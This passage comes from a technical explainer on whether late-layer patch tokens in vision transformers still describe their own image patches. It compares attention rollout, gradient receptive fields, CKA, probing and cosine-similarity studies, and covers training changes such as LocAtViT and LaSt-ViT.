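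Rollout also attributes every feature of a token to the same mixture of patches, even if one feature at the floor token responds to floorboards and another to signs of despair. It is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular feature can be interpreted locally.

### What attention weights leave out

The update that a token receives depends on the vectors it averages as well as on their weights. With a single head, and leaving out layer normalization, token i becomes

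$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where f(x_j) is the value vector of token j after multiplication by the output matrix. The contribution of token j has the length A_ij ‖f(x_j)‖.

In the small example, the floor token's attention weight on the face is 0.28, twice its weight on itself (0.14). But the face's value (0, 1) is half as long as the floor's value (2, 0), so both contribute vectors of length 0.28. Kobayashi and colleagues argued for taking these lengths into account in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight* (2020). In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), they extended the analysis to the residual connection and layer normalization. Both papers are about text, but the same algebra applies to image patches.

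Rollout includes the residual connection, but always with a weight of one half. In the example, the floor token has length 2 and its update has length 1.47, so one half is a reasonable guess. If all the value vectors were ten times shorter, with the same queries and keys, the update would have length 0.15 and the token would barely change. Rollout would still put the floor's share at 0.57, because the attention weights would be the same. If the share were instead based on the lengths of the contributing vectors, it would rise from 0.61 to 0.93.

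With uniform attention, as shown earlier, choosing one half mixes the tokens almost completely within 12 layers. A rollout map that covers the whole image could therefore reflect this assumption more than what the network does.

Measuring contributions by vector length also has weaknesses. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel, but the method still counts both in full. A long contribution may also have no effect on a feature if it is perpendicular to the feature's direction. Like rollout, the method does not track what the MLPs do with a contribution after it arrives.

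### Effective receptive fields

Gradients avoid most of these choices because they measure a pixel's effect on a token through the whole network. Luo and colleagues used them to find a unit's effective receptive field, the region of pixels that noticeably influence it. They measured the influence of a pixel x on a unit y with the partial derivative ∂y/∂x.

To compute it, they set the gradient to 1 at the chosen unit and to 0 at all others, then propagate it backward through the network to the pixels. One backward pass gives the influence of every pixel on that unit. The result depends on the image, so they average over many images. In a vision transformer, this calculation accounts for the value vectors, the residual connections, the normalization and the MLPs. It also accounts for the indirect effect that a patch has through its query, which rollout misses because it treats the attention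 weights as fixed.

Measuring an effective receptive field requires a cutoff for which pixels have a noticeable influence. In one measurement, Luo and colleagues counted every pixel with more than about 4.5% of the central pixel's influence. They also reported that skip connections (also called residual connections) make the effective receptive fields of convolutional networks smaller. In a network for labelling street scenes, the theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective one was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 after. They concluded that much local information survives many layers of convolution.

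Raghu and colleagues applied the method to vision transformers. They computed the absolute gradients of the image's central token with respect to the pixels, then averaged over 32 images and all components of the token. In ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections, the effective receptive field grew gradually with depth. In the vision transformers it was larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network, though a strong peak remained at the token's own patch.

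They also measured the output of each attention step before the residual connection adds the old token to it. In later layers, the token's own patch did not dominate this output, so what attention adds to a late token comes from across the image. The peak at the token's own patch appears once the old token is added. The MLP outputs had a strong peak even before the addition, plausibly because the MLP's input is the full token, including everything the residual connection has preserved.

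*Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found a similar peak in the final layer of a wider range of models. For ViT-B with patches of 8, 16 or 32 pixels, the central token depended mainly on its own patch and only slightly on the others. DeiT, DeiT III and BEiT, which have nearly the same architecture but different training, gave similar results. XCiT and Swin, which have extra components for exchanging information between neighbouring patches, had wider receptive fields. ViT-L also had a wider field than smaller models, but only after training.

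Among the other patches, nearby ones had more influence than distant ones. Kim and colleagues traced this to the position embeddings. When they replaced the trained embeddings with random numbers, nearby patches had no more influence than distant ones.

They also examined models that add a learned number to each attention score according to the relative position of the two patches. In most layers, these numbers were larger for nearby patches and roughly followed a bell curve. The last two of the 12 layers showed no such pattern, which fits the finding that the highest layers attend globally.

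Kim and colleagues' method may make the receptive field look narrower than it is. They average all components of the token before taking the gradient, so if a patch raises one component and lowers another, the two effects can cancel. They also set negative gradients to zero, which hides patches that lower the average.

The layer normalization at the end of the network causes a further problem. It makes the components of each token average to zero, then multiplies each one by its own learned factor and adds a learned constant. The average that Kim and colleagues study therefore changes with the image only because these factors differ. This average corresponds to one particular direction in the token, which may not be typical of the features people want to interpret. Raghu and colleagues used absolute gradients and also found the peak, so the peak probably isn't just a product of these choices.

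All gradient measurements also describe only the effects of very small changes, so a gradient map can miss evidence on which a feature depends. Suppose a "despair" feature rises as pills become visible, then levels off once they are unmistakable. In a clear photograph, slightly changing the pills' pixels would have almost no effect on the feature, so their gradient would be close to zero, even though removing the pills altogether might switch the feature off.

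*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) examines an unusual kind of model: vision transformers trained on retinal waves, which are patterns of activity that sweep across the retina before birth. Their gradient-based receptive fields grew from layer to layer, whereas the gradient maps of untrained models looked much the same in every layer. The growth in these networks therefore comes from training and not from stacking attention layers alone.

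The broader surveys by Raghu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues do not cover DINOv2 or DINOv3, the large models that many researchers now interpret. Those models have the same kind of residual connections, so they probably also have a peak at the token's own patch, but its size could be quite different.

### Why the peak persists

Raghu and colleagues explain the peak by the strength of the residual connection. At each attention or MLP step, they compared the length of the vector that the residual connection carries forward with the length of the update:

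$$\text{norm ratio} = \frac{\|z\|}{\|f(z)\|}$$

Here z is the old token and f(z) is the output of the attention step or the MLP. A high ratio means the step changes the token only slightly. For the floor token in the example, the ratio is 2/1.47, or about 1.4.

The norm ratio for an attention step gives a rough estimate of r, the share of a token that each layer keeps in the idealised mixing model described earlier. If a token is k times as long as its update, it supplies about k/(k + 1) of the combined length. Rollout fixes r at one half, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. To keep 95% of itself in each layer, a token would have to be 19 times as long as its update. This conversion ignores the vectors' directions and the part of the update that comes from the token's own value.

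In ViT-B/16, Raghu and colleagues found higher ratios than in a ResNet throughout the network. They also found that in the first half of the network, the [CLS] token stays nearly unchanged while attention and the MLPs change the patch tokens considerably. In the second half, the patch tokens change little and the [CLS] token changes rapidly, mostly through the MLPs. Comparing directions gave the same result, with late patch tokens pointing almost the same way before and after each step.

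This pattern makes sense for a model that classifies images from the [CLS] token alone. The patch tokens first exchange information and build descriptions, which the [CLS] token then collects. In the late layers, patch tokens still attend across the whole image, but the updates are small compared with what the tokens already contain.

However, a high norm ratio in the second half does not by itself explain a peak at the token's own patch. The residual connection carries forward whatever the token contains at that point, including what it took in from other patches in the first half. If the early layers had replaced most of the token's own content, the later layers would have preserved that mixture just as well. For the peak to reach the final layer, some of the patch's own influence must also have survived the early layers, where the updates are larger.

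The ratio can also overstate how much useful content a token keeps. If all tokens share a large constant component, it lengthens every token and raises the ratio without carrying information about any particular patch. Tokens may also grow longer with depth because each layer adds to them, so updates of constant length would produce ratios that rise with depth. Even a short update can determine whether a feature is active if it points in that feature's direction. This ViT-B/16 was trained only on ImageNet, so the ratios may differ in models trained on more data.

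Raghu and colleagues tested the role of residual (skip) connections by training several vision transformers, each with these connections removed from a different block. They compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of representations arrange the same examples. Early and late layers have high CKA scores with each other in an ordinary vision transformer, but in the altered models, the layers before the missing connections had very little similarity to the layers after them. Removing the connections from one of the middle blocks lowered performance by 4%.

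The experiment confirms that the residual connections cause the similarity between early and late layers. It is weaker evidence about the peak, because CKA compares how layers represent whole sets of images and does not show which pixels influence a token. The altered models could also have adapted during training. For example, their heads could have learned to attend more to the token's own patch, preserving local content without a residual connection. The modest loss of performance shows that a model can still classify images fairly well when one block interrupts the direct path, but classification may not require each token to keep representing its own patch.

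### Global attention and centred influence

The two sets of results are compatible. Attention weights describe only where an update comes from, while gradients describe the whole token, including the part the update left in place. The idealised model shows that both can hold in the same network.

Suppose attention is uniform in all 12 layers and each layer keeps 95% of every token. With 196 patches, the attention distance is about 117 pixels in every layer, so every head is global. Yet, as calculated earlier, a token's own patch has about 230 times as much influence on it as any other patch, so a map of influence would show one bright patch on a nearly black background.

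Each patch in that dark background falls far below the 4.5% cutoff that Luo and colleagues used. By that standard, the effective receptive field would be a single patch, although nearly half of the token comes from outside it. If each layer kept 80% of the token instead, every other patch would have about 6% of the influence of the token's own patch, and the effective receptive field would cover the whole image. Whether a late token counts as local or global can therefore depend on the cutoff.

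We also can't infer much about individual features from a peak. In the worked example, the floor token's first number came from the floor and its second from the pills and the face. A receptive field that averages over both numbers would have a strong peak at the floor, because the residual connection passes the first number on in full. A late token can likewise have a clear peak at its own patch even if some of its features depend mainly on other parts of the image.

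## Whether late tokens still describe their own patch

A gradient map shows which pixels influence a token, but not what the token represents, so researchers have also compared late tokens directly with the pixels of their patches and with other tokens. Their results seem to conflict. In 2021, Raghu and colleagues found that most final-layer tokens resemble their own patch more than any other patch. In 2026, Hajimiri and colleagues reported that patch tokens gradually lose their local structure and come to resemble the [CLS] token.

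### Centered kernel alignment

A token in ViT-L/16 has 1,024 numbers and its patch has 768 pixel values, so there is no direct way to subtract one from the other. CKA, the similarity score described earlier, can compare tokens with patches despite their different lengths.

Take m images. Let each row of X be the token at one position in one image, and let each row of Y be the pixels of one patch in that image. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then have m rows and m columns. The entry of K for images a and b measures how alike their tokens are, and the same entry of L measures how alike their patches are. If images with similar patches also have similar tokens, K and L show the same pattern. CKA scores the match:

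$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}},\qquad \text{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\text{vec}(K')\cdot\text{vec}(L')}{(m-1)^2}$$

HSIC stands for Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, and vec writes a matrix out as one long list. K′ and L′ are the centred versions of K and L, computed after subtracting each column's average over all images from X and Y. Anything in a token that is the same for every image therefore doesn't affect the score. Neither does rotating all the vectors or multiplying them all by the same number.

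If each token and each patch is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose a patch has brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four images, and its token has values 10, 20, 40 and 30. The correlation is 0.8, so CKA is 0.64.

### Late tokens and their pixels

Raghu and colleagues measured the CKA similarity between individual final-layer tokens and every patch of the input image, averaging 20 estimates made from 10,240 images each. Interior tokens were most similar to their own patch. Edge tokens also resembled patches elsewhere along the edge, perhaps because the borders of a photograph often show the same background. The pattern held for ViT-B/32, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14. In a ResNet, the final-layer vectors were about equally similar to patches from a broad area.

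These results are strong evidence that tokens stay tied to their own patches even in deep layers. However, they show only that a token resembles its own patch more than it resembles any other single patch, so it may still consist mostly of context.

Suppose a token holds two numbers. The first is the brightness of its own patch, and the second is the average brightness of the other 195 patches, rescaled to have nine times the variance of the first across images. If the patches vary independently, the token's CKA is 0.11 with its own patch and 0.005 with any other patch. A map of these scores would have one clear bright spot at the token's own patch, although 90% of the token's variance comes from the other patches. Only a feature that follows the first number can be read from that patch alone.

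CKA also doesn't show where a token's content came from. Neighbouring patches in photographs tend to look alike, so a token could resemble its own patch because it took in information from the patches around it. The gradient peaks described earlier make the token's own patch the more likely source.

### [CLS] training and average pooling

The match between tokens and patches depends heavily on how the model is trained. Some vision transformers have no [CLS] token and classify the average of all final patch tokens instead, which is called global average pooling. Let z_i be the final state of patch token i, W the classifier's matrix, y the class scores and ℓ the loss. Leaving out the final normalization, the two designs send these training signals to a patch token:

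$$\text{[CLS]: } y=Wz_{\text{CLS}},\;\; \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}=0 \qquad\qquad \text{pooling: } y=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j Wz_j,\;\; \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}=\frac{1}{N}W^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}$$

With pooling, every final patch token receives the same push toward the correct class. Hajimiri and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a bird, where pooling also pushes the background patches toward "bird". With a [CLS] token, patch tokens receive a training signal only in earlier layers, where the [CLS] token still attends to them.

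Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers with average pooling, keeping the earlier settings except for a lower initial learning rate. The final tokens matched their own patches much less clearly. Attention is global in both designs, so this comparison suggests that much of the loss of locality comes from the training objective and not from attention alone.

They also tested how well the class of the whole image can be predicted from single tokens. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the frozen network's activations, for each token position in ViT-B/32, using ten labelled images per ImageNet class. In the last layer of the pooled model, a single token did about as well as the average of all tokens. In the [CLS] model, single patch tokens did poorly.

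In the [CLS] model, averaging all tokens worked about as well as using the [CLS] token until the last several layers, where the accuracy of the averaged tokens levelled off. The [CLS] token therefore seems to collect much of its class information late in the network, while the patch tokens remain more local.

A token may contain context even when a probe fails, because much context is of little use for identifying the image's class. The token for a patch of floor could contain information about nearby pills without indicating which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the photograph belongs to. Ten images per class may also be too few to detect a weak signal.

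### Conflicting results for the last layer

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, reached a different conclusion about the final layer. They took a ViT-B/16 trained to classify ImageNet images from the [CLS] token and applied its classifier to one patch token at a time, without further training.

| Token given to the classifier | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
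| [CLS] token | 84.20% |
| Patch token, best position | 80.16% |
| Patch token, average over positions | 75.75% |

Most final patch tokens in this model therefore contain enough information to classify the whole image. Ghiasi and colleagues found that features in earlier layers were still local. One feature in the fifth layer was active on the gravel in a photograph but not on the lizard sitting on it. In the last layer, a feature that responds to shopping carts was active fairly evenly across the whole image.

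They also ran the network without a [CLS] token in the first 11 layers, then inserted one before the twelfth layer, with the same value for every image. Accuracy fell only to 78.61%, so the [CLS] token could collect most of the information needed for classification in a single layer.

They suggest that patch tokens become global because the network processes them the same way as the [CLS] token. Training adjusts the last layer's query matrix and MLP only to produce a good [CLS] token, but the patch tokens pass through them too. If a patch token forms a query similar to the [CLS] token's, it gathers similar information. The loss doesn't discourage this, because it ignores the final patch tokens.

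Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that all tokens contain roughly the same information after the last layer. The accuracies they report don't establish this, because a token can contain both the image's class and details of its own patch. In the two-number example, a classifier could use the second number while CKA detected the first.

The conflict over single-token classification is harder to explain, since Raghu and colleagues found that it worked poorly in a [CLS] model. Their model used larger patches and was trained on JFT-300M, and they fitted new probes on only ten images per class. The final patch tokens may also differ between the models. The loss doesn't constrain these tokens, so they may stay local in one trained model and carry global information in another.

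In both studies, tokens are still localized shortly before the last layer. *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between layers in a 24-layer DINOv3. It scored how distinct the tokens of different facial regions were, and the score dropped from 4.93 at layer 18 to 1.48 at the final layer. The paper suggests that the final layer normalization caused the drop. If so, the lower score wouldn't mean that tokens had taken in more context, because layer normalization processes each token separately.

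People who want to interpret patch tokens therefore have good reason to avoid the last layer, as Lim and colleagues did when they trained their SAE on CLIP.

### Similarity to neighbours and to the [CLS] token

Hajimiri and colleagues measured how patch tokens change with depth in a standard ViT-Base trained on ImageNet. Their locality score is the average cosine similarity between a patch token and the tokens of the eight patches around it. They averaged this score over all positions and all images in the ImageNet validation set.

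A high score can mean that nearby tokens describe the same object or that all tokens have become alike. To tell these apart, the paper also measures the average cosine similarity between patch tokens and the [CLS] token. In the standard model, this similarity rose steadily with depth and peaked in the final layers. The paper concludes that global information comes to dominate the patch tokens.

However, neither measure compares a token with its patch. The locality score measures how smoothly tokens vary across the image. At the border between a white wall and a dark door, tokens that described only their own patches would differ sharply and get a low score. Replacing each token with the average of its neighbours would raise the score, even though the tokens would describe their own patches less accurately.

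Patch tokens can also become more similar to the [CLS] token without exchanging information if all tokens share a large component, as in the earlier example of (100, 1) and (100, −1). If that component is the same in every image, CKA removes it by centring, but cosine similarity includes it. Late tokens could therefore look global by cosine similarity and local by CKA in the same model. Comparing patch tokens with the [CLS] token of a *different* image would help to show whether this is happening, because a constant component would make those tokens similar too.

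The result also depends on where in a layer researchers measure it. In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues followed the tokens of 1,000 images through a large DINOv2 model. Attention made patch tokens much more similar to the [CLS] token, but the layer normalization before the next attention step brought the similarity down to zero or below. Similarity among patch tokens stayed positive and changed little. Some components were large only in patch tokens and others only in the [CLS] token, so rescaling the components can separate the two types of token.

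Some evidence suggests that rising similarity has practical drawbacks. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that patch tokens became more similar to the [CLS] token as training continued. After 200,000 training steps, a map of the patches most similar to a chosen patch was smooth and well localized, but such maps later became less consistent. Performance also declined on dense prediction, meaning tasks that need an answer at every image location. These declines coincided with the rising similarity, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

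Similarity between patch tokens doesn't rise with depth in every model. In *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers*, Römer and Dickscheid (2026) trained two small 12-layer models to reconstruct hidden parts of videos, then measured the average cosine similarity between all pairs of patch tokens. In the smaller model, similarity rose slightly until the last three layers, where it rose more strongly. In the larger model, it changed little with depth.

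Römer and Dickscheid also compared ordinary training with a method that trains each block of layers separately. They showed the models moving stripe patterns, blacked out all but one patch, and measured how much accuracy a linear probe lost in identifying properties such as the stripes' orientation. From the second block onward, the probe lost a larger share of its accuracy with the separately trained models. Römer and Dickscheid suggest that any single patch has less influence in these models.

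This test provides little evidence about individual tokens, because the probe used the average of all tokens. An almost entirely black image is also very unlike the videos the models trained on.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Training objective | Training data | Measure | Late patch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Classify from [CLS] | JFT-300M | CKA with pixels | Closest to own patch |
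| Raghu and colleagues | Classify from the average token | JFT-300M | CKA with pixels | Much less localized |
| Ghiasi and colleagues | Classify from [CLS] | ImageNet | Classifier on single tokens | Mostly reveal the class, in the last layer |
| Hajimiri and colleagues | Classify from [CLS] | ImageNet | Cosine similarity to [CLS] | Increasingly similar |
| Römer and Dickscheid | Reconstruct hidden video patches | UCF101 (video clips) | Cosine similarity between patches | More alike in one of two models |

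Only the effect of the training objective has been tested fairly directly, by comparing [CLS] training with pooling. The data may matter too, since the largest models didn't learn local attention heads from ImageNet alone. But no study in the table changes the data while keeping the model and the measure the same.

The choice of measure alone could explain much of the disagreement. CKA with pixels tests whether a token contains local content, and a classifier tests whether it contains global content, so both can succeed on the same token. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest components, whether or not they carry information about the image.

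### Training patch tokens to stay local

Hajimiri and colleagues also tried to keep patch tokens local by changing the model in two ways. They call the result LocAtViT (Locality-Attending Vision Transformer).

The first change favours nearby patches in every attention layer. Before the softmax, the model adds a bonus to the score that patch p gives to patch t:

$$S_{pt}=\alpha_p\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(\Delta_{\text{row}})^2}{\sigma_{p,\text{row}}^2}+\frac{(\Delta_{\text{col}})^2}{\sigma_{p,\text{col}}^2}\right]\right)$$

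The two Δ terms are the distances between the patches in rows and columns. The model computes the strength α and the widths σ from each token's query, so the bias towards nearby patches can be strong for one token and negligible for another. With α = 2 and both widths equal to 1, a token's own patch gets a bonus of 2, an adjacent patch gets 1.21 and a patch five columns away gets almost nothing. These bonuses multiply the attention weights by about 7.4, 3.4 and 1 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, so the token can still attend to distant patches. The [CLS] token has no position, so attention to or from it gets no bonus.

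The other change, patch refinement, gives the final patch tokens a training signal. It adds one more attention step before the classifier, without any new learned matrices:

$$z^{+}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{zz^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)z$$

The classifier still uses only the [CLS] row of the result, but that row is now a weighted average that includes the final patch tokens. Unlike average pooling, it gives different patches different weights.

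To test the patch tokens, Hajimiri and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and added a small network that labels every location in an image. The table below gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU) for ViT-Base on three segmentation datasets. For each category, mIoU divides the area shared by the prediction and the correct answer by the total area they cover, then averages over categories.

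| Model | ADE20K | PASCAL Context | COCO Stuff | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ViT | 28.40 | 43.10 | 30.43 | 80.99% |
| With average pooling | 27.99 | 41.97 | 29.88 | 81.84% |
| With nearby bonus only | 30.26 | 44.36 | 32.21 | 82.00% |
| With patch refinement only | 29.89 | 44.03 | 32.16 | 82.19% |
| LocAtViT (both changes) | 32.64 | 45.35 | 33.62 | 82.31% |

On ADE20K, the two changes together gained 4.24 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. One reason may be that without refinement, the bonus in the last layer gets no training signal, since it affects only the final patch tokens.

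In the much smaller ViT-Tiny, the ADE20K score rose from 17.30 to 23.47. Refinement alone raised it to 21.60, achieving about 70% of the total gain without making attention more local. This suggests that much of the standard model's weakness came from the lack of a training signal for the final patch tokens, not just from global attention.

Patch tokens in LocAtViT were also less similar to the [CLS] token than those in the standard model, and LocAtViT had a higher locality score after the third layer. We should expect the higher score, because tokens that attend more to their neighbours usually become more like them.

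LocAtViT also did better in a test that requires no training on segmentation. The test labels each token by looking up the most similar tokens in a set of labelled images. For ViT-Base, the score on PASCAL VOC rose from 55.8 to 58.7. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on training an extra network to read the tokens.

### What good segmentation shows

Accurate segmentation shows that late tokens contain information about the object at their location, but not that this information came from their own patches. A plain blue patch could belong to the sky, the sea or a shirt, and its token can indicate which only if it contains information from the surroundings. Adding context to tokens therefore improves segmentation, as long as the context helps to identify the object at each token's location.

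In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su (2026) tested locality in a small model trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels, by checking whether the patch most similar to the [CLS] token in each image lay on the main object. It did so more often in early layers than in late ones, yet the early layers were much worse for segmentation. Adding the [CLS] token's information to each patch token improved the results. Su tested only one small architecture, and the check measures how well the [CLS] token matches the object, so it gives only indirect evidence about what the other patch tokens contain.

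Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, which compares models trained with DINO alone to models trained with DINO and iBOT, an objective also used in DINOv2 and DINOv3. DINO trains the [CLS] token to agree across different crops of an image. iBOT hides some patches from the model and trains it to predict what a second network, which sees the whole crop, outputs at those positions. iBOT therefore trains patch tokens directly, but the model has to infer a hidden patch's content from its surroundings.

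Weng and colleagues measured two kinds of local information. To test appearance, they trained a linear decoder to recover six properties of a patch from its token, including average colour, edges and texture. To test matching, they cropped a tenth of an image, enlarged it and ran it through the model separately. They then checked whether each token from the crop was most similar to a token from the correct region of the full image. Random guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

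They ran the comparison for four model sizes, all trained on ImageNet. Adding iBOT had these effects in the final layer:

| Model | Matching accuracy | Recovery of appearance | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | −11.8 points | Roughly unchanged | Better |
| ViT-B | −16.9 points | Roughly unchanged | Better |
| ViT-L | +3.3 points | Worse on all six properties | Better |
| ViT-H | +4.0 points | Worse on all six properties | Better |

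Segmentation improved at every size, but one of the two kinds of local information declined. In ViT-B, for example, iBOT made tokens for windows harder to distinguish from tokens for the rest of a building. This doesn't lower segmentation scores, because the correct label for both is "building".

A linear decoder may recover less of a patch's appearance from a late token even though the information is still there in another form. When recovery succeeds, the information may have come from other patches, since the colour of a patch of sky can often be predicted from the sky around it.

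## Training experiments that restrict or redirect attention

Trained models differ in data, size and training method at once, so comparing them can't settle why some tokens in late layers lose their connection to their own patch. Several researchers have instead changed single parts of the design, retrained the models and measured the effect on the patch tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) blame the combination of attention across the whole image and training objectives that concern only the image as a whole.

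### Patch Score and Point-in-Box

Their main measure is the Patch Score, the cosine similarity between a patch token and the [CLS] token:

$$S_p=\frac{x_p\cdot x_{\text{CLS}}}{\|x_p\|\,\|x_{\text{CLS}}\|}$$

A convolutional network has no [CLS] token, so the average of its final patch vectors takes its place. Each model's Point-in-Box score is computed over all ImageNet validation images with a single annotated object. It is the percentage of these images in which the patch with the highest Patch Score lies inside the box that marks the object.

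| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 68.4% | 42.7% |
| DINO (no labels) | 71.1% | 45.3% |
| CLIP (captions) | 53.9% | 39.8% |

In all three vision transformers, the patch most similar to the [CLS] token lay outside the object's box in more than half of the images. Adding registers, which are extra tokens where a model can store global information, did not help. The label-trained model scored 41.5% with them.

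These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. The chance that a random patch lands in the box equals the box's share of the image, and objects in ImageNet photographs often fill much of the frame, so a score of 42.7% could be close to chance. The comparison with ResNet is also uneven because ResNet's summary is an average of its patch vectors. Patches with long vectors pull that average toward themselves, and in a trained classifier these are probably patches on the object. The [CLS] token is a separate token that passes through the network alongside the patches, so it need not resemble the ones it drew information from.

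### Deleting the highest-scoring patches

Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input images of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with those with the highest Patch Scores, did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the 70% with the lowest scores cut accuracy by up to 60%.

The researchers conclude that information about the object has moved into background tokens. The highest-scoring patches mostly show background, and the model can classify the image without their pixels. Yet their tokens resemble the [CLS] token, which encodes the class. If those tokens contain class information, it could only have come from other patches through attention.

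The argument assumes that a token resembling the [CLS] token contains class information, but a large shared component could produce the same resemblance, as described earlier. Patch Score also depends on what else a token contains. Suppose the first number in each token describes its own patch, the second describes the image's class, and the [CLS] token is (0, 1). A floor token of (0.5, 1) has a Patch Score of 0.89. A dog token of (3, 2) contains twice as much class information but scores only 0.55, because it also contains a lot about the dog's appearance. Background patches could therefore get the highest scores simply because they are plain.

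Ghiasi and colleagues' test of single patch tokens supports the conclusion more directly. Accuracy averaged about 76% across all positions. Many of those positions must have shown background, so background tokens contained class information, at least in that model's last layer.

Shi and colleagues go further and propose that the [CLS] token relies on these background tokens. In their account, which they call "lazy aggregation", the easiest way to reduce the loss early in training is to spread object information over the many background tokens and collect it from there. The masking experiment doesn't test this, because it removes a patch's pixels but keeps its token, which can still take in information about the object. The resemblance could also arise in the opposite direction, with background tokens copying from the [CLS] token. The direction doesn't matter for reading features from single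 patches, because a feature for "dog" could be active on a patch of grass either way.

### Larger patches and attention windows

To test the role of the training signal, Shi and colleagues trained ViT-Base with 28-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel ones. This reduces the number of patches in a 224-pixel image from 196 to 64 and the proportion of background patches by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 44% to 52%, while accuracy fell from 62% to 55%.

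Both models were trained with one label per image, so we can learn little about the training signal from this result. The tokens may not have changed much either. With proportionally fewer background patches, even a randomly chosen patch would fall on the object more often, which could account for much of the eight-point rise.

In their other experiment, they restricted attention directly by replacing the global attention in a ViT-Small with window attention, in which a token can attend only to tokens in the same window. The window size was 4.

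| Layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8% |

Here the patches and labels stay the same, so the 9.7-point rise is better evidence that global attention contributes to the effect. But even when no layer had global attention, the best-matching patch lay outside the box in 40% of the images. Model size may matter nearly as much, since the unmodified ViT-Small scored 7.4 points higher than the ViT-B/16 in the comparison with ResNet.

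Accuracy fell in both experiments, which raises the possibility that weaker models have higher Point-in-Box scores for some unrelated reason. This is less likely because a ViT-B/16's score barely changed during training, from about 42% to 44%, while its accuracy climbed. However, a network that cannot combine distant evidence may differ from one that has only begun to learn.

Shi and colleagues interpret the nearly flat curve as a sign that object information spreads into the background from the start of training. That is doubtful, because the [CLS] token contains little class information early in training, so a background token could resemble it at that stage without having received any.

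### Changing how the model forms its summary

Their proposed remedy, LaSt-ViT (LazyStrike ViT), leaves attention between patches global and changes how the model computes the summary. The summary no longer comes from a token that attends to all patches. For each of its components, or channels, the model selects some of the patches and averages their values:

1. It treats the list of numbers in each patch token as a signal and smooths it with a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes from one channel to the next.
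2. It gives each patch a stability score in each channel, the smoothed value divided by the difference between the smoothed and original values.
3. In each channel, it averages the original values of the K patches with the highest scores.

Shi and colleagues expect object tokens to vary less from channel to channel than background tokens. There is no obvious reason to expect this in advance, because the order of channels in an ordinary transformer is arbitrary: shuffling them consistently throughout the network doesn't change its output. But LaSt-ViT uses this assumption during training, so the model can learn a channel order that fits it.

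Point-in-Box rose from 42.7% to 55.1% in the label-trained model, from 44.5% to 69.7% with DINO and from 39.8% to 50.1% with CLIP. Part of this increase is expected because a summary made from selected patches tends to resemble them. But the selection rule contains no information about where the object is, so this resemblance doesn't explain why the selected patches lie on the object.

The most informative test varies the number of selected patches in a ViT-B/16 trained on captions. Shi and colleagues segmented images without further training by comparing each patch token with the model's representations of category names.

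| How the model forms the summary | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (mIoU, VOC) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over all patches | 55.8% | 10.7 |
| Highest value in each channel | 53.1% | 71.9 |
| Most stable patch (K = 1) | 53.5% | 72.7 |
| 49 most stable patches | 55.8% | 75.8 |
| 98 most stable patches | 56.2% | 75.9 |
| All 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5 |

With K = 196, the method is ordinary average pooling, and training pushes every patch token equally toward the caption. With K = 98, it pushes only half of the patches in any given channel. Reducing K from 196 to 98 raised the segmentation score from 13.5 to 75.9 without reducing accuracy. Patches could attend to the whole image in both cases, so the range of attention can't explain the difference. The stability score isn't essential, since taking the highest value in each channel instead produced most of the gain.

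A ViT-B/32 trained on labels gave a similar result. Selecting 7 of its 49 patches instead of averaging all of them raised its score for locating objects on VOC 2007 from 15.8 to 32.1, while accuracy stayed within 0.1 points. Unlike window attention, this change improves the patch tokens without weakening the model. However, better segmentation doesn't show that the tokens' content is local.

### Separate weights for [CLS] and patch tokens

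An ordinary vision transformer uses the same weights for the [CLS] token and the patch tokens, although the [CLS] token has to summarize the image and the patch tokens have to describe places in it. Marouani and colleagues tested whether this sharing harms the patch tokens. They suspected that the network uses capacity to separate the two kinds of token through layer normalization.

In one experiment, large DINOv2 models were trained with separate weights for the [CLS] token and the patch tokens in some layers. All tokens still attended to one another, and the losses were unchanged. Segmentation performance was measured as mIoU averaged over three datasets.

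| Separate weights | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 64.5 |
| Normalization, all layers | 85.1% | 65.6 |
| Queries, keys and values, first third of layers | 85.4% | 64.7 |
| Both of the above | 85.2% | 66.6 |
| Both, plus attention output and MLP in the first third | 85.3% | 66.1 |

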